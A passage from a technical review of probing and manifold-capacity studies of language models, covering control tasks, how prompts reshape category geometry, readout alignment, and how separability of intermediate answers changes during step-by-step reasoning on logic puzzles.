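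Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it to predict tags accurately. The same confusion of word and tag later appeared in the capacity results.

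This kind of control would be useful for capacity measurements too. Mamou and colleagues shuffled labels among individual vectors, which breaks the labels' link to both the word and its real tag. Giving each word a fixed random tag would break only the link to the real tag. In the early layers, we should expect these fake tags to have a capacity well above the floor, especially those that cover only a few words. The capacity gap between real and fake tags at each layer would then measure grammar more cleanly than the gap between real tags and the floor.

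Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks look too little like language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. That is a serious limitation here, because words with several tags are the ones for which context matters.

As another remedy, Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure effort as the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains two standard ways to compute this number. One adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to its prediction error. The other trains the probe on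 the data in sequence and adds up the surprisal of each new label, measured before the probe trains on it. The labels take fewer bits to transmit when a probe can learn the tags from a layer after a few examples than when it needs thousands.

The sequential version would suit the BERT puzzle because it combines the 10/90 and 80/20 regimes in one number. But the result still depends on the amount of data. In the example with the noisy label and the raw bits, the ranking by description length also flips as the dataset grows.

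*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies control tasks to part-of-speech probes, for the original reason that a probe could simply learn that "walk" is a verb. More recent work focuses on what to compare a score with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, set by what simple features of the input predict, and a ceiling, set by the best score the full input allows. The probe's result is then the share of the gap between them that its score covers.

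Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies of language models. Probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education or income group from a chat model's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. By contrast, probes trained to recognise true statements about numbers scored 0.97 on translations, where the text-only baseline was at chance.

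We can do a rough version of this for BERT base, with the embedding layer's 89.99% as the floor and 97.96%, the score of the best published tagger without pretraining at the time, as a stand-in for the ceiling. The probe then covers 48% of the gap at layer 1, 87% at layer 6 and 77% at layer 12. On this scale, the rise through the first half of the network is large, and the later decline is easier to see than in the raw scores.

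Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, go further and call probe accuracy neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. A linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough set of random features. They therefore also predict the activations from the labels and measure how much of the variance the labels explain. Their experiments are on image models, but one result looks much like BERT's. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, a probe's score for reading object positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of the activations' variance that the positions explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

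*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear structure means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The opposite trends for the 25 ambiguous words and the 33 balanced tags in the same network support this. The survey adds that researchers often confuse a feature being linearly readable with the model using it. Probes and capacity test only whether the feature is linearly readable.

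## What do instructions and examples in a prompt do to category manifolds?

Mamou and colleagues had to retrain BERT to make it better at separating parts of speech, but a decoder-only model can switch tasks without retraining. It can classify the same sentence by mood or by topic depending on its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Kirsanov and colleagues used manifold capacity to study whether a prompt separates the categories inside the model or only gets the model to produce the right word when the categories are already separate. They found some of both. Prompts change capacity, but two prompts with nearly the same capacity can differ greatly in accuracy.

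### One sentence, three labels

Kirsanov and colleagues wanted sentences that belong to several categories at once. They found no existing dataset with enough of them, so they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000. Each sentence has a sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), one of five topics such as health or sports, and one of five intents such as literal or sarcastic. A sentence about dreading a blood test result, for example, counts as fear, health and literal. The researchers told Claude to imply the emotion and topic without naming them, which makes the sentences harder to sort by keyword. They drew the prompt examples from half of the sentences and formed the manifolds from the other 500.

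The main experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They were repeated on Gemma 2 2B and on two public datasets, AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and TREC (questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for), with about 65 texts per category.

The baseline prompt contains only "Text:", the sentence and "Category:". An instruction prompt adds an opening line that introduces the classification task and lists the five categories. A demonstration prompt instead opens with 1 to 40 solved examples, spread as evenly as possible over the categories. A soft prompt consists of 1 to 20 vectors, rather than words, placed before the sentence's token vectors. Gradient descent tunes these vectors on the training sentences while the model's weights stay fixed.

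For each prompt, they measured capacity for each sentence's average vector and at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the category. The sentence's vectors can be affected by the examples or the instruction, which come before it, but not by the closing "Category:", which comes after it.

### Where in the network each prompt acts

In the sentence averages, examples raised the capacity of the sentiment manifolds in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. The instruction hardly changed it. Kirsanov and colleagues labeled the examples with the correct category words, with arbitrary letters, or with consistently swapped category words, so that joyful examples might carry the label "Anger". Capacity followed nearly the same curve in all three cases. The example sentences must therefore have produced the rise, probably because they show the model what kind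 of text to expect, which a list of category names doesn't do.

Context length alone probably doesn't explain the effect. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tracked the path of Gemma 2's activations through a text. The path became straighter as context accumulated in ordinary language and in structured grid tasks, but this pattern did not hold in question answering or in tasks the model had to learn from a few examples.

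At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 through the final layers, and even a couple of examples raised it more. But the model answered less accurately with five or fewer examples than with the instruction, even though a few examples separated the categories better. With more than five examples, it answered more accurately than with the instruction, and accuracy soon levelled off.

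Soft prompts did not change the early layers, and the peak around layer 12 never appeared. At the last token, capacity in the later layers rose during tuning and ended between the levels for instructions and examples. Yet soft prompts of every length gave more accurate answers than examples did. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly improves the match between the activations and the model's output layer. That seems plausible, since gradient descent optimizes only the output, and a few tuned vectors are a poor substitute for sample sentences.

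Independent work supports the finding that instructions act mainly on the later stages. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave three language models and three vision-language models the same items under two different instructions. In one case, they asked Llama 3 8B to name either the topic or the emotion of each of 1,920 short stories. The difference between the last-token activations under the two prompts was tiny in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth. Under each prompt, the items came to group by the category the instruction asked about.

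They then looked for the simplest geometric operation that turns one set of activations into the other. A shift, a rigid rotation and uniform scaling together accounted for much of the change. These operations preserve the shape of every cloud, and rotation and uniform scaling also leave capacity unchanged. The fitted map nearly reproduced the grouping by the instructed category only when it could also mix dimensions, which lets it stretch and shear the clouds. Most of the change an instruction makes to the activations may therefore be irrelevant to separability, while the rest makes the categories easier to separate.

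### Flatter clouds and better-placed clouds

To find the source of these gains, Kirsanov and colleagues tracked the shape of each cloud with the participation ratio and the largest pairwise distance. To describe the clouds' relative positions, they measured how strongly the axes of different clouds align with each other and how strongly each cloud's axes align with its own centre. They call these two alignment measures the correlation structure.

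For a single task, examples lowered the dimension of the sentence-level sentiment clouds and improved their correlation structure. At the last token, the rise in capacity under instructions came mostly from the lower dimension and partly from the correlations. This attribution rests on comparing the curves, which is weaker evidence than recomputing capacity with one property held fixed, as Cohen and colleagues had done to find each property's share.

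In the more revealing experiment, Kirsanov and colleagues prompted the model for each task and measured the manifolds for all three label sets each time, giving nine combinations. The prompt and the manifolds match in three of these, such as a sentiment prompt with sentiment manifolds, and don't match in the other six, such as a topic prompt with sentiment manifolds. The researchers divided each capacity by its value for the baseline prompt.

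For sentence averages in the middle layers, both kinds of example made the sentiment clouds easier to separate, but examples labelled by sentiment helped more than those labelled by topic. This fits the earlier result that the example sentences matter more than their labels. The dimension of the clouds fell in both cases, which explains the general improvement but not why sentiment labels helped more. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute that difference to the relative positions of the clouds.

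At the last token, matching examples raised capacity from about layer 12 to the end of the network. Examples of another task raised it in the earlier layers but lowered it in the last ones, where each additional example lowered it further. The clouds' dimension fell with more examples in both cases, although separation improved in one and worsened in the other. The two cases differed in how each cloud's axes lined up with its centre.

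Under the earlier formulas, clouds can become lower-dimensional and harder to separate at the same time. In a 768-dimensional space, about 128 clouds with a radius of 1 and a dimension of 10 can be separated. If their dimension falls to 8 while the correlation between their centres rises from 0 to 0.5, only about 121 can be separated. The higher correlation more than cancels the gain from the lower dimension. A study that reported only the dimension would have described this change as untangling.

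Soft prompts worsened the trade-off. Tuning a soft prompt for one task sharply reduced last-token capacity for the other two, more than examples did. This loss appeared even in the sentence averages of the later layers. Again, the relative arrangement of the clouds explained the difference better than their individual shapes.

This is probably because the last token is used only to predict the next word. If that word will be "Sports", information about sentiment doesn't help in the final layers. Stephenson and colleagues had seen something similar in speech networks, where training to recognise words tangled the manifolds for individual speakers. In Llama, the weights stay fixed, and the prompt determines which set of categories remains separate.

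### Readout alignment

The study centres on five-example prompts. Kirsanov and colleagues tested many random sets of five examples. Each set should have contained one example from each of the five categories, so a missing category can't explain a bad result. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but capacity at the last token of the final layer hardly changed. Even the worst sets gave a much higher capacity than the instruction did, and their capacity curves across layers looked nearly identical to those of the best sets.

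This can happen because the unembedding applies a linear readout, a vector of weights, for each token. The model chooses between "Joy" and "Anger" by which side of a plane the activation falls on, and training fixed that plane. Capacity measures how easily some plane can separate the clouds, while accuracy depends on how well the model's own plane separates them. Readout alignment is how closely the model's plane matches the planes that separate the clouds.

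Suppose the joy sentences cluster tightly around +1 on some axis and the anger sentences around −1. A plane at 0 separates them perfectly. If the model's plane is at −1.5 instead, every sentence falls on the "Joy" side, and the model gets all the anger sentences wrong. If the plane is at right angles to a good one, it divides the sentences along an unrelated axis, and the answers are no better than guesses. The clusters, and therefore their capacity, are the same in all three cases.

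Kirsanov and colleagues scored an answer as correct only if the first token of the right label scored highest in the entire vocabulary. A model that always answered "Joy" would be right a fifth of the time. Runs with accuracy below 0.1 did worse than that, so in many of them the top token was probably not a category name, or the model matched the names to the wrong categories. Comparing only the five labels' scores would show how much of the spread in accuracy comes from each cause.

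Similarly, when the examples swapped the labels, for instance calling joyful sentences "Anger", the model did badly at both the new labelling and the original one, but last-token capacity was about as high as with correct labels. Capacity doesn't depend on what the categories are called, so the joy cloud can be perfectly separate from the anger cloud whichever name the model is supposed to give it. To answer correctly, the model would have had to move the joy cloud to the "Anger" side of the plane, but it didn't. By contrast, using arbitrary letters as labels lowered last-token capacity a good deal, and accuracy was lower too, so in that case the geometry helps explain the errors.

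Kirsanov and colleagues inferred poor readout alignment from results that capacity did not explain. They recommend measuring alignment directly, by training a classifier on the activations and comparing its accuracy with the model's, but leave this to future work. *Two Speeds of Learning*, which shares two authors with their study, later used this accuracy gap to measure misalignment. Others had already reported such gaps.

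*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) replaces the unembedding with a simple classifier. It averages the last activations for a few labelled prompts of each class, then gives a new prompt the label of the nearest average. Across six models and ten datasets, this beat methods that rely on the label tokens by roughly 20% to 50%. The study used 16 labelled prompts per class, but the classifier still did better with only one. The competing methods had the same extra data, so that can't explain the advantage. Most of them correct the model's bias towards certain labels by rescaling their probabilities, which can move the model's separating plane only in a limited range of directions, whereas the class averages can put a plane anywhere.

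Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They prove that on a task with two labels, accuracy can't exceed the share of activations that the best single plane classifies correctly, because the unembedding itself separates the two labels with a plane. Accuracy reaches that ceiling when no other token outscores both labels and the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors points the same way as the best separating direction. The two kinds of failure in the five-example runs are violations of these conditions.

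They then measured both quantities in seven Llama and Gemma models, using a logistic classifier on held-out activations for separability and several scores for alignment with the label vectors. In prompts with examples, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, and alignment rose sharply only after that. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy was about 81% with eight examples and almost zero with none, so without examples the model must usually have ranked some other word above the right label. Separability differed little between the two cases. Going from 4 to 24 examples also barely changed separability, while alignment improved steadily.

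*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated these two measurements on film reviews, AG News and TREC, and again found that classes became separable in the early to middle layers and lined up with the output vectors only in the last layers.

Yang and colleagues thus attribute nearly all of the benefit of examples to alignment, whereas Kirsanov and colleagues also found large gains in capacity. Most of this difference comes from the use of different measures. A classifier may already be close to its best score without any examples, while capacity can still increase. Probe scores and capacity also diverged in BERT, but there they moved in opposite directions, which they don't do here.

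Misalignment also occurs with no examples in the prompt. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took an activation for the text "The keys to the cabinet" from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B. The activation gives "is" with that checkpoint's unembedding matrix, but "are" with the matrix from the end of training. This is especially clean evidence because only the readout changes. The activation already contained the number of the subject, but the model's output layer could not yet use it. In small models that they trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the unembedding alone closed this gap sooner.

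### Tasks cut from the model's own activations

*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports a close relation between geometry and accuracy, which is surprising if accuracy depends so much on the readout.

The model already represents sentiment before it is given any examples, which makes it hard to tell learning from recall. To get tasks of graded difficulty that the model could not recall, Xiong and colleagues built them from its activations. They ran sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour through the model, averaged each sentence's activation vectors at one layer, and chose a direction in the activation space. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0 depending on which side of the middle it fell along that direction.

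One direction was the axis that a logistic regression finds when it separates moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the activations. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much of the activations' variance lies along them. The sentences differ most along the first component and barely differ along the 512th. Most components have little to do with morality or any other obvious meaning.

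The design comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to test whether a model can report on its own activations. Llama 3.1 8B learned the logistic direction best and the early components better than the late ones. Its accuracy stayed well below the theoretical upper bound, even though its own activations defined the labels.

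In the 2026 study, each prompt was a long chat of up to 500 sentences, each followed by its score. The model had to predict each score from the sentences before it. Xiong and colleagues compared only the model's output scores for the tokens "0" and "1". They ran 100 such sequences for each direction and layer, then ran each again with 0 and 1 swapped. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

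As the prompt included more examples, capacity rose and the clouds' radius and dimension fell, but only for the logistic direction and the leading components. Capacity stayed low for the trailing components. Across all eight models, accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83, with dimension at −0.87 and with radius at −0.78.

These correlations are strong, but they result partly from the design, because the variance along the chosen direction affects both of the correlated quantities. If normally distributed activations are split at the middle of one axis, the centre of each half lies 0.8 standard deviations from the middle along that axis. When the axis carries 10% of the total variance, the points in each half lie about 4 times as far from their own centre as that centre lies from the middle. When it carries 0.1%, they lie about 40 times as far. Halves split along a high-variance axis are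 therefore easier to separate, even before the model has learned anything.

The same variance also makes the task easier to learn. Suppose a learner averages the vectors of the examples in each class and picks the class with the nearer average. With the first axis and a participation ratio of 50, it would classify about 88% of new sentences correctly after ten examples per class. With the second, it would classify only about 54% correctly after 250 examples per class, barely better than guessing, because the random variation in the averages is much larger than the difference between them.

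Xiong and colleagues found that the language models behave much like this learner, which psychologists call a prototype model. They compared the language models' answers with those of six kinds of learner, all working on the language models' final-layer sentence vectors. Besides the prototype model, one learner stores every example and weighs them by similarity, one copies the label of the nearest example, and one adjusts a linear classifier by gradient descent after each label. The other two are a Bayesian version of the averaging rule and a Kalman filter, which also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates. The prototype model came closest to the language models' probabilities.

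I wouldn't read too much into the margin over the Bayesian version, since its estimate of each class centre becomes the plain average once there are enough examples. The comparison is more informative about the learners that store individual examples or fit a classifier. The context has also reshaped the vectors before any learner receives them, so part of the learning happens before the averaging starts. Xiong and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to this family of tasks, but it agrees well with the success of the nearest-average classifier, which uses the same rule for a different purpose.

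The prototype account also explains why the models fall short of the upper bound. The difference between two category averages is a good direction for separating the categories only if the variance in other directions is small enough. A learner that accounted for that variance could in principle do better on the same activations.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Kirsanov and colleagues found that accuracy varied sixfold or more while capacity stayed nearly constant, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy and capacity rise and fall together. The studies differ in almost every design choice that could affect this result.

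| | Kirsanov and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between data points | the choice and number of examples | the labelling direction, the model and the number of examples |
| What each data point averages over | 500 test sentences after one set of examples | 200 prompts at one position |
| Number of examples | 1 to 40 | up to 500 |
| Activations measured | last token, final layer | sentence average, final layer |
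| Correct answer | top-scoring token in the vocabulary | the higher of "0" and "1" |

The second row probably matters most. Xiong and colleagues compute capacity at a given position from the sentences that occupy it in all of their prompts, because each prompt supplies only one sentence there. They also average accuracy over those prompts. If some prompts had better examples than others by chance, this pooling and averaging would remove the differences before the correlation was calculated. The result of the five-example experiment consists entirely of such differences.

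The range of tasks has the same effect. Their data run from a direction that captures morality to one that is close to noise, so capacity can vary widely. In the five-example runs, the sentences, categories and number of examples are all the same, and capacity barely varies. Two quantities can correlate strongly across very different tasks and hardly at all within one task, much as height predicts who wins at basketball between children and adults better than it does among professionals.

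The strength of the correlation depends on what goes into the pool. In the appendix of the 2026 study, Xiong and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-4B, on five datasets that included film reviews and political statements. They found the same qualitative changes, but the correlations with accuracy weakened to 0.52 for capacity, −0.58 for dimension and −0.55 for radius. The correlation was only 0.34 for a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the distance between the class centres with the spread inside the classes. Capacity explains 69% of the variance in accuracy in the first pool and 27% in the second. All four correlations in the appendix have p-values below 0.001, but these aren't very informative because successive positions in a sequence aren't independent data points.

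Token position explains the conflict better than layer does, since both studies used the final layer. Kirsanov and colleagues measured the activation that the unembedding reads. Xiong and colleagues measured activations from the sentence, but the model's answer comes from the activation just after "Score:". Their capacity therefore doesn't show whether that last activation lines up with the tokens "0" and "1". It describes the sentence representations from which the model has to work out its answer.

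Their capacity values also come from the formula that assumes unrelated manifolds. With two classes of equal size, subtracting the overall mean leaves the two centres exactly opposite each other, which violates that assumption as much as possible. The values are best read as a summary of each cloud's width relative to the distance between the two.

The scoring rule compares only two tokens, so the model also can't lose points by ranking a third word first, as it may have done in the worst five-example runs. A model that always preferred "1" would score 50% for every direction, because half of the prompts swap the labels.

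The two results are compatible because separability sets a ceiling on accuracy, as Yang and colleagues proved, and alignment determines how close the model gets to it. With five examples of a familiar task, the categories are well separated and alignment is the bottleneck, so accuracy depends on which examples the prompt contains. With hundreds of examples of an unfamiliar task, the model has had plenty of opportunity to work out which token goes with which category, so separability is more likely to be the bottleneck. As this account predicts, Kirsanov and colleagues found that accuracy varied most for prompts with few examples.

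The ceiling account still needs a direct test. One could cut off each of Xiong and colleagues' sequences after five examples, follow it with a few hundred test sentences, and measure capacity and accuracy for each prompt at the token where the model gives its answer. If the account is right, the two should correlate weakly at five examples and more strongly as the prompts get longer. Training a classifier on the same activations would show how much of the remaining error comes from the readout.

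## How does separability change while a model reasons step by step?

The prompting experiments measured capacity at fixed positions, such as the last token before the answer. But a model that reasons in writing produces new activations for every token it generates, so separability can also change along the text. To measure this change, Chun and colleagues had a model write out solutions to logic puzzles with 31 intermediate answers. At many points in the text, they measured how easily a plane could separate puzzles in which a given answer was true from those in which it was false. Capacity for each answer rose just before the model wrote it, fell soon afterwards, and rose again, less strongly, when a later step depended on that answer.

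### Puzzles with known intermediate answers

Each puzzle is a nested expression such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))", where "xor" is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The expression forms a tree whose nodes are the operations. In the main experiment, 16 nodes at the bottom combine pairs of constants, eight nodes above them combine those results, and so on up to a single node at the top. The nodes are numbered from the bottom up, so node 19 combines the results of nodes 5 and 6. Half of the 256 trees evaluate to true.

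The main model was Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. It solved 98% of the puzzles when it wrote out its steps, but only 59%, barely better than guessing, when it had to answer immediately.

The other task looks more like ordinary text. The model reads a short description of an applicant and decides whether the person meets requirements for age, income, credit score and savings. It then combines these four answers into two group results and a final decision, for a total of seven answers per applicant. This task also has 256 items.

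Chun and colleagues repeated the puzzles on Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and a free-prose version of the eligibility task on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the number of correct runs out of 256.

| Task | Model | Followed the format | Every step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 251 | 254 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 242 | 248 |
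| Logic puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | 192 | 170 | 200 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Ministral 3 8B | 256 | 197 | 213 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Qwen2.5-7B | 255 | 111 | 166 |

Capacity rose and then fell in every row, but the replications on weaker models are less convincing than the main result. gpt-oss-20b broke the required format in a quarter of its runs, and Qwen2.5-7B got all seven answers right for fewer than half of the applicants. If Qwen2.5-7B's errors were independent, it would still have been right on about 89% of individual steps, which may be why the pattern still appears.

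### Lining up the activations

The solutions differ in length, so the hundredth token of one may belong to a different step from the hundredth token of another. Chun and colleagues therefore had the model use a fixed layout. For every node, it writes a header with the node's number, a line beginning "Logic:" that restates the operation, and a line beginning "Result:" that gives the answer. These strings appear in the same order in every solution, so the last token of each string gives one activation per puzzle at the same stage of the work. The free-prose task has no such strings, so there they used the ends of words within each line.

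Measuring at "Result:" also avoids trivial separation. One or two tokens later, the text contains "True" or "False", and the activations would separate because the model's answer is already in its input.

At each position, they grouped the 256 activations by the correct value of one node and computed capacity with the cone projection from GLUE. Repeating this for every node gave one curve per node across the whole solution. The floor is again about 0.016.

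The common layout removes another confound, which *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B deductive, inductive and abductive problems, and a linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been detecting the benchmark. When they removed the effects of benchmark identity, number of answer options and response length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance.

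That drop was guaranteed because the labels for benchmark and type of reasoning were identical. The experiment therefore can't establish that format was the only difference, but it shows that the perfect score was uninformative. This problem affects the logic puzzles much less because their true and false cases share one format.

### Following one node

The most detailed plots come from a smaller tree with 15 nodes, where node 11 combines nodes 5 and 6. At layer 20, the capacity for node 5 starts to rise as the model begins the step for node 5 and peaks at "Result:", just before the answer. The capacity falls back to near the floor while the model works on nodes 6 to 10, then rises to a lower peak at node 11, where the activations separate by the values of nodes 5, 6 and 11.

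Each token in a transformer has its own residual stream, so the activation at node 5's "Result:" doesn't change after the model computes it, and its separability stays the same. The falling curve therefore means that later tokens collect less information about node 5, or that other information in their activations makes it harder to separate. Chun and colleagues describe the fall as the model erasing the answer from the residual stream to make room for the next one, which is misleading. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point, describing the reasoning tokens as the only lasting carrier of information between generation steps.

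We should also expect the peak at "Result:" from any model that gets the answer right. The model is about to write "True" or "False", and its last layers have to separate the two so that the unembedding can choose between them. The directions of the separating planes support this explanation. At "Result:", they point the same way for every node, presumably along the axis that distinguishes the two words. At "Logic:", a few tokens earlier, only the bottom nodes share a direction, and the directions for the rest are mostly at right angles to each other.

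The early rise is therefore more informative than the peak. Capacity already increases at the header, before the model has restated the operation. At that point, the model can retrieve the operation from the problem statement and, for higher nodes, the children's results from its own earlier text.

### Which layers, and how many dimensions?

In Ministral, the increase in capacity at the header and at "Logic:" begins in layers 13 to 15. At "Result:", capacity rises strongly in every layer. Once the model moves on to the next node, capacity for the old node stays raised in the early layers, probably because they still pick up the answer from the text just before. It drops in layers 13 to 15 and stays low in the layers above. The model therefore first brings in a node's value in the middle layers, and later stops passing it on in those same layers.

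This layer pattern comes from one model, and the replications each used a single layer, layer 26 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 13 in gpt-oss-20b. Two studies of other kinds of reasoning found different effects of layer depth, though both grouped activations by the kind of step rather than by its answer. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that the steps of mathematical reasoning occupy regions that become more separable in deeper layers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* sorted reasoning into eight operations and found them easiest to separate in intermediate layers.

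Chun and colleagues also estimated the dimension of all 256 activations together, using the participation ratio and a method based on each point's two nearest neighbours. Both estimates stayed at about 10 throughout the solution. They conclude that the model saves room in the residual stream by keeping only a few answers separable at a time.

The low number isn't a sampling artefact, because the correction for sample size described earlier barely changes it. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) also corrects for the number of recorded units, but this makes almost no difference with 4,096 dimensions.

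But the model doesn't seem to be short of dimensions. Storing all 31 answers along separate directions would take 31 of 4,096 dimensions, less than 1%. The activations also span many more than 10 directions. A capacity near the floor corresponds to a critical dimension near 128, and the critical dimension can't exceed the number of directions the activations span. So when a node's capacity is that low, the activations must span more than a hundred directions. Most of these have little variance, and the participation ratio mainly counts the few with a lot.

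The low dimension may also have nothing to do with managing memory. All 256 activations come from the same string in the same layout, so they have less room to vary than activations from ordinary text. *Reasoning Emerges from Constrained Inference Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that such compression is widespread during inference but isn't enough for reliable reasoning.

### Probes stay accurate after capacity falls

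Chun and colleagues also trained support vector machine and logistic regression probes at each position. Probe accuracy peaked at "Result:" too, but stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two nodes. By then, the old node's capacity was near its minimum.

They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the activations still contain the answer, and high capacity as a sign that the answer is in a form the next computation can use. On this view, the gap between the two arises because the model rotates old answers out of the directions it computes with, so that they don't interfere with the current step, but a probe can still find them.

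The main evidence offered for rotation is that the plane that separates a node when the model solves it is mostly perpendicular to the plane that separates it when the parent needs it. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016. A plane fitted to only 256 points also depends partly on chance variation among them.

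The consistency of the directions is more convincing. When a parent needs its children, the plane for the left child has nearly the same direction at every node of the tree, and so does the plane for the right child. This would almost never happen by chance, and it suggests that the model applies one local rule throughout the tree, with separate places for the left and right inputs.

A simpler explanation for the gap between probes and capacity is that the spread within each class changes while the direction separating the classes stays the same. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the true and false activations differ along one axis and vary along 50 others. Each class fills a 50-dimensional ball, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. If the radius of each ball is a fifth of its centre's distance from the origin, the critical dimension is about 3 and the capacity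 about 0.7. If the radius is five times that distance, the critical dimension is about 48 and the capacity about 0.04. The same plane separates the balls perfectly in both cases.

Only the ratio of radius to distance matters here, so capacity could fall because the difference between true and false shrinks, which narrows the margin around the plane, or because other variation grows, such as information about the next node's operation and inputs. Measuring the distance between the class centres and the spread of each class separately would distinguish these causes, but Chun and colleagues report neither.

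In both cases, a layer whose weights pick out the right axis could still use the answer. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes a small critical dimension as a sign of robust separability, meaning that the classes stay separable after a severe random projection. This description fits the measurements well and doesn't imply anything about which information the next layer can use.

Capacity can also keep changing after probe accuracy reaches its ceiling. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* reports a similar gap outside reasoning, in image recognition. The accuracy of a VGG-11 network levelled off quickly, but the geometry of its classes went through at least four stages throughout training, beginning with a compression of each class.

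The 90% figure also needs a higher baseline than 50%. With random inputs, "and" is false three times out of four, "or" is true three times out of four, and "xor" is balanced. If the three operations are equally common, a probe that detects only the operation can be right about two thirds of the time. This can't explain an accuracy above 90%, but it makes the margin over chance smaller than a 50% baseline suggests.

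### Silencing the child values

In the standard layout, the parent's "Logic:" line repeats the children's values. For node 19, the model might write "[05] and [06]" and then "True and True". The second rise in capacity could therefore come from writing those words, whether or not the model needs it for its computation.

Chun and colleagues tested this by removing information from the line. In a mild version, the model named the two children but didn't write their values. In a stronger version, it replaced the whole expression with 15 asterisks, which take up the same number of tokens. The children's capacity still rose during the parent's step in both versions, and in the mild version the curves did not differ significantly from those for the standard layout. The same happened in the eligibility task, where Ministral got all 256 applicants right with the group logic masked.

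This is good evidence that the second rise doesn't depend on repeating the children's names or values. However, in this "silent chain of thought" test, the model still writes a "Result:" line for every node, so each child's value is already in the text when the parent's step begins, even if that step has no written working.

The children were separable in every condition, so the experiment can't show what would happen without separability. It therefore doesn't confirm the stronger claim, made in the caption of an appendix figure, that separable children are "functionally necessary" to compute the parent's value. Attention may copy each child's value to the parent's position in a form that happens to be linearly separable, while the layers that compute the parent rely on some other feature of the activations. An "xor" also requires a nonlinear step, since no weighted sum of its two inputs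 can separate its true cases from its false ones. To show necessity, an experiment would have to make the children inseparable at the parent's position and find that the model then gets the parent wrong.

In the runs with asterisks, nodes near the top of the tree had lower accuracy and lower capacity, which Chun and colleagues present as a positive correlation. But because they group activations by the correct answer, the model's mistakes alone could produce this correlation. Grouping by the answer the model wrote would remove this effect.

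### Does attention bring the values back?

If later tokens have to collect a child's value from the earlier text, attention is the obvious way to do it. Chun and colleagues measured a parent's attention to a child as the largest layer-20 attention weight from any token in the parent's "Logic:" line to any token in the child's "Result:" line. Parents attended strongly to their own children. For direct children, this score correlated at 0.72 with the child's capacity at the end of the parent's "Logic:" line.

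They conclude that the model preferentially attends to earlier answers when these are linearly separable. It is at least as plausible that attention makes the answers separable, because they measured the child's capacity at the parent's position, in activations that attention helps to build. When attention copies more of the child's value there, the true and false cases should be further apart. Some third factor, such as the child's height in the tree, could also raise both attention and capacity. And the attention score is the largest weight across all heads, so it may come from a head that copies something other than the value.

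In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four models that had to answer short logic problems without written steps. They identified attention heads that attend from the question or the expression back to the "True" and "False" tokens in the stated facts, and replaced the output of those heads with an average. In the two Qwen3 models, accuracy dropped far more than when they did the same to randomly chosen heads outside the groups they had identified. The result was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The experiment supports the idea that fetching these truth values matters, but it doesn't test whether the fetched values must be separable.

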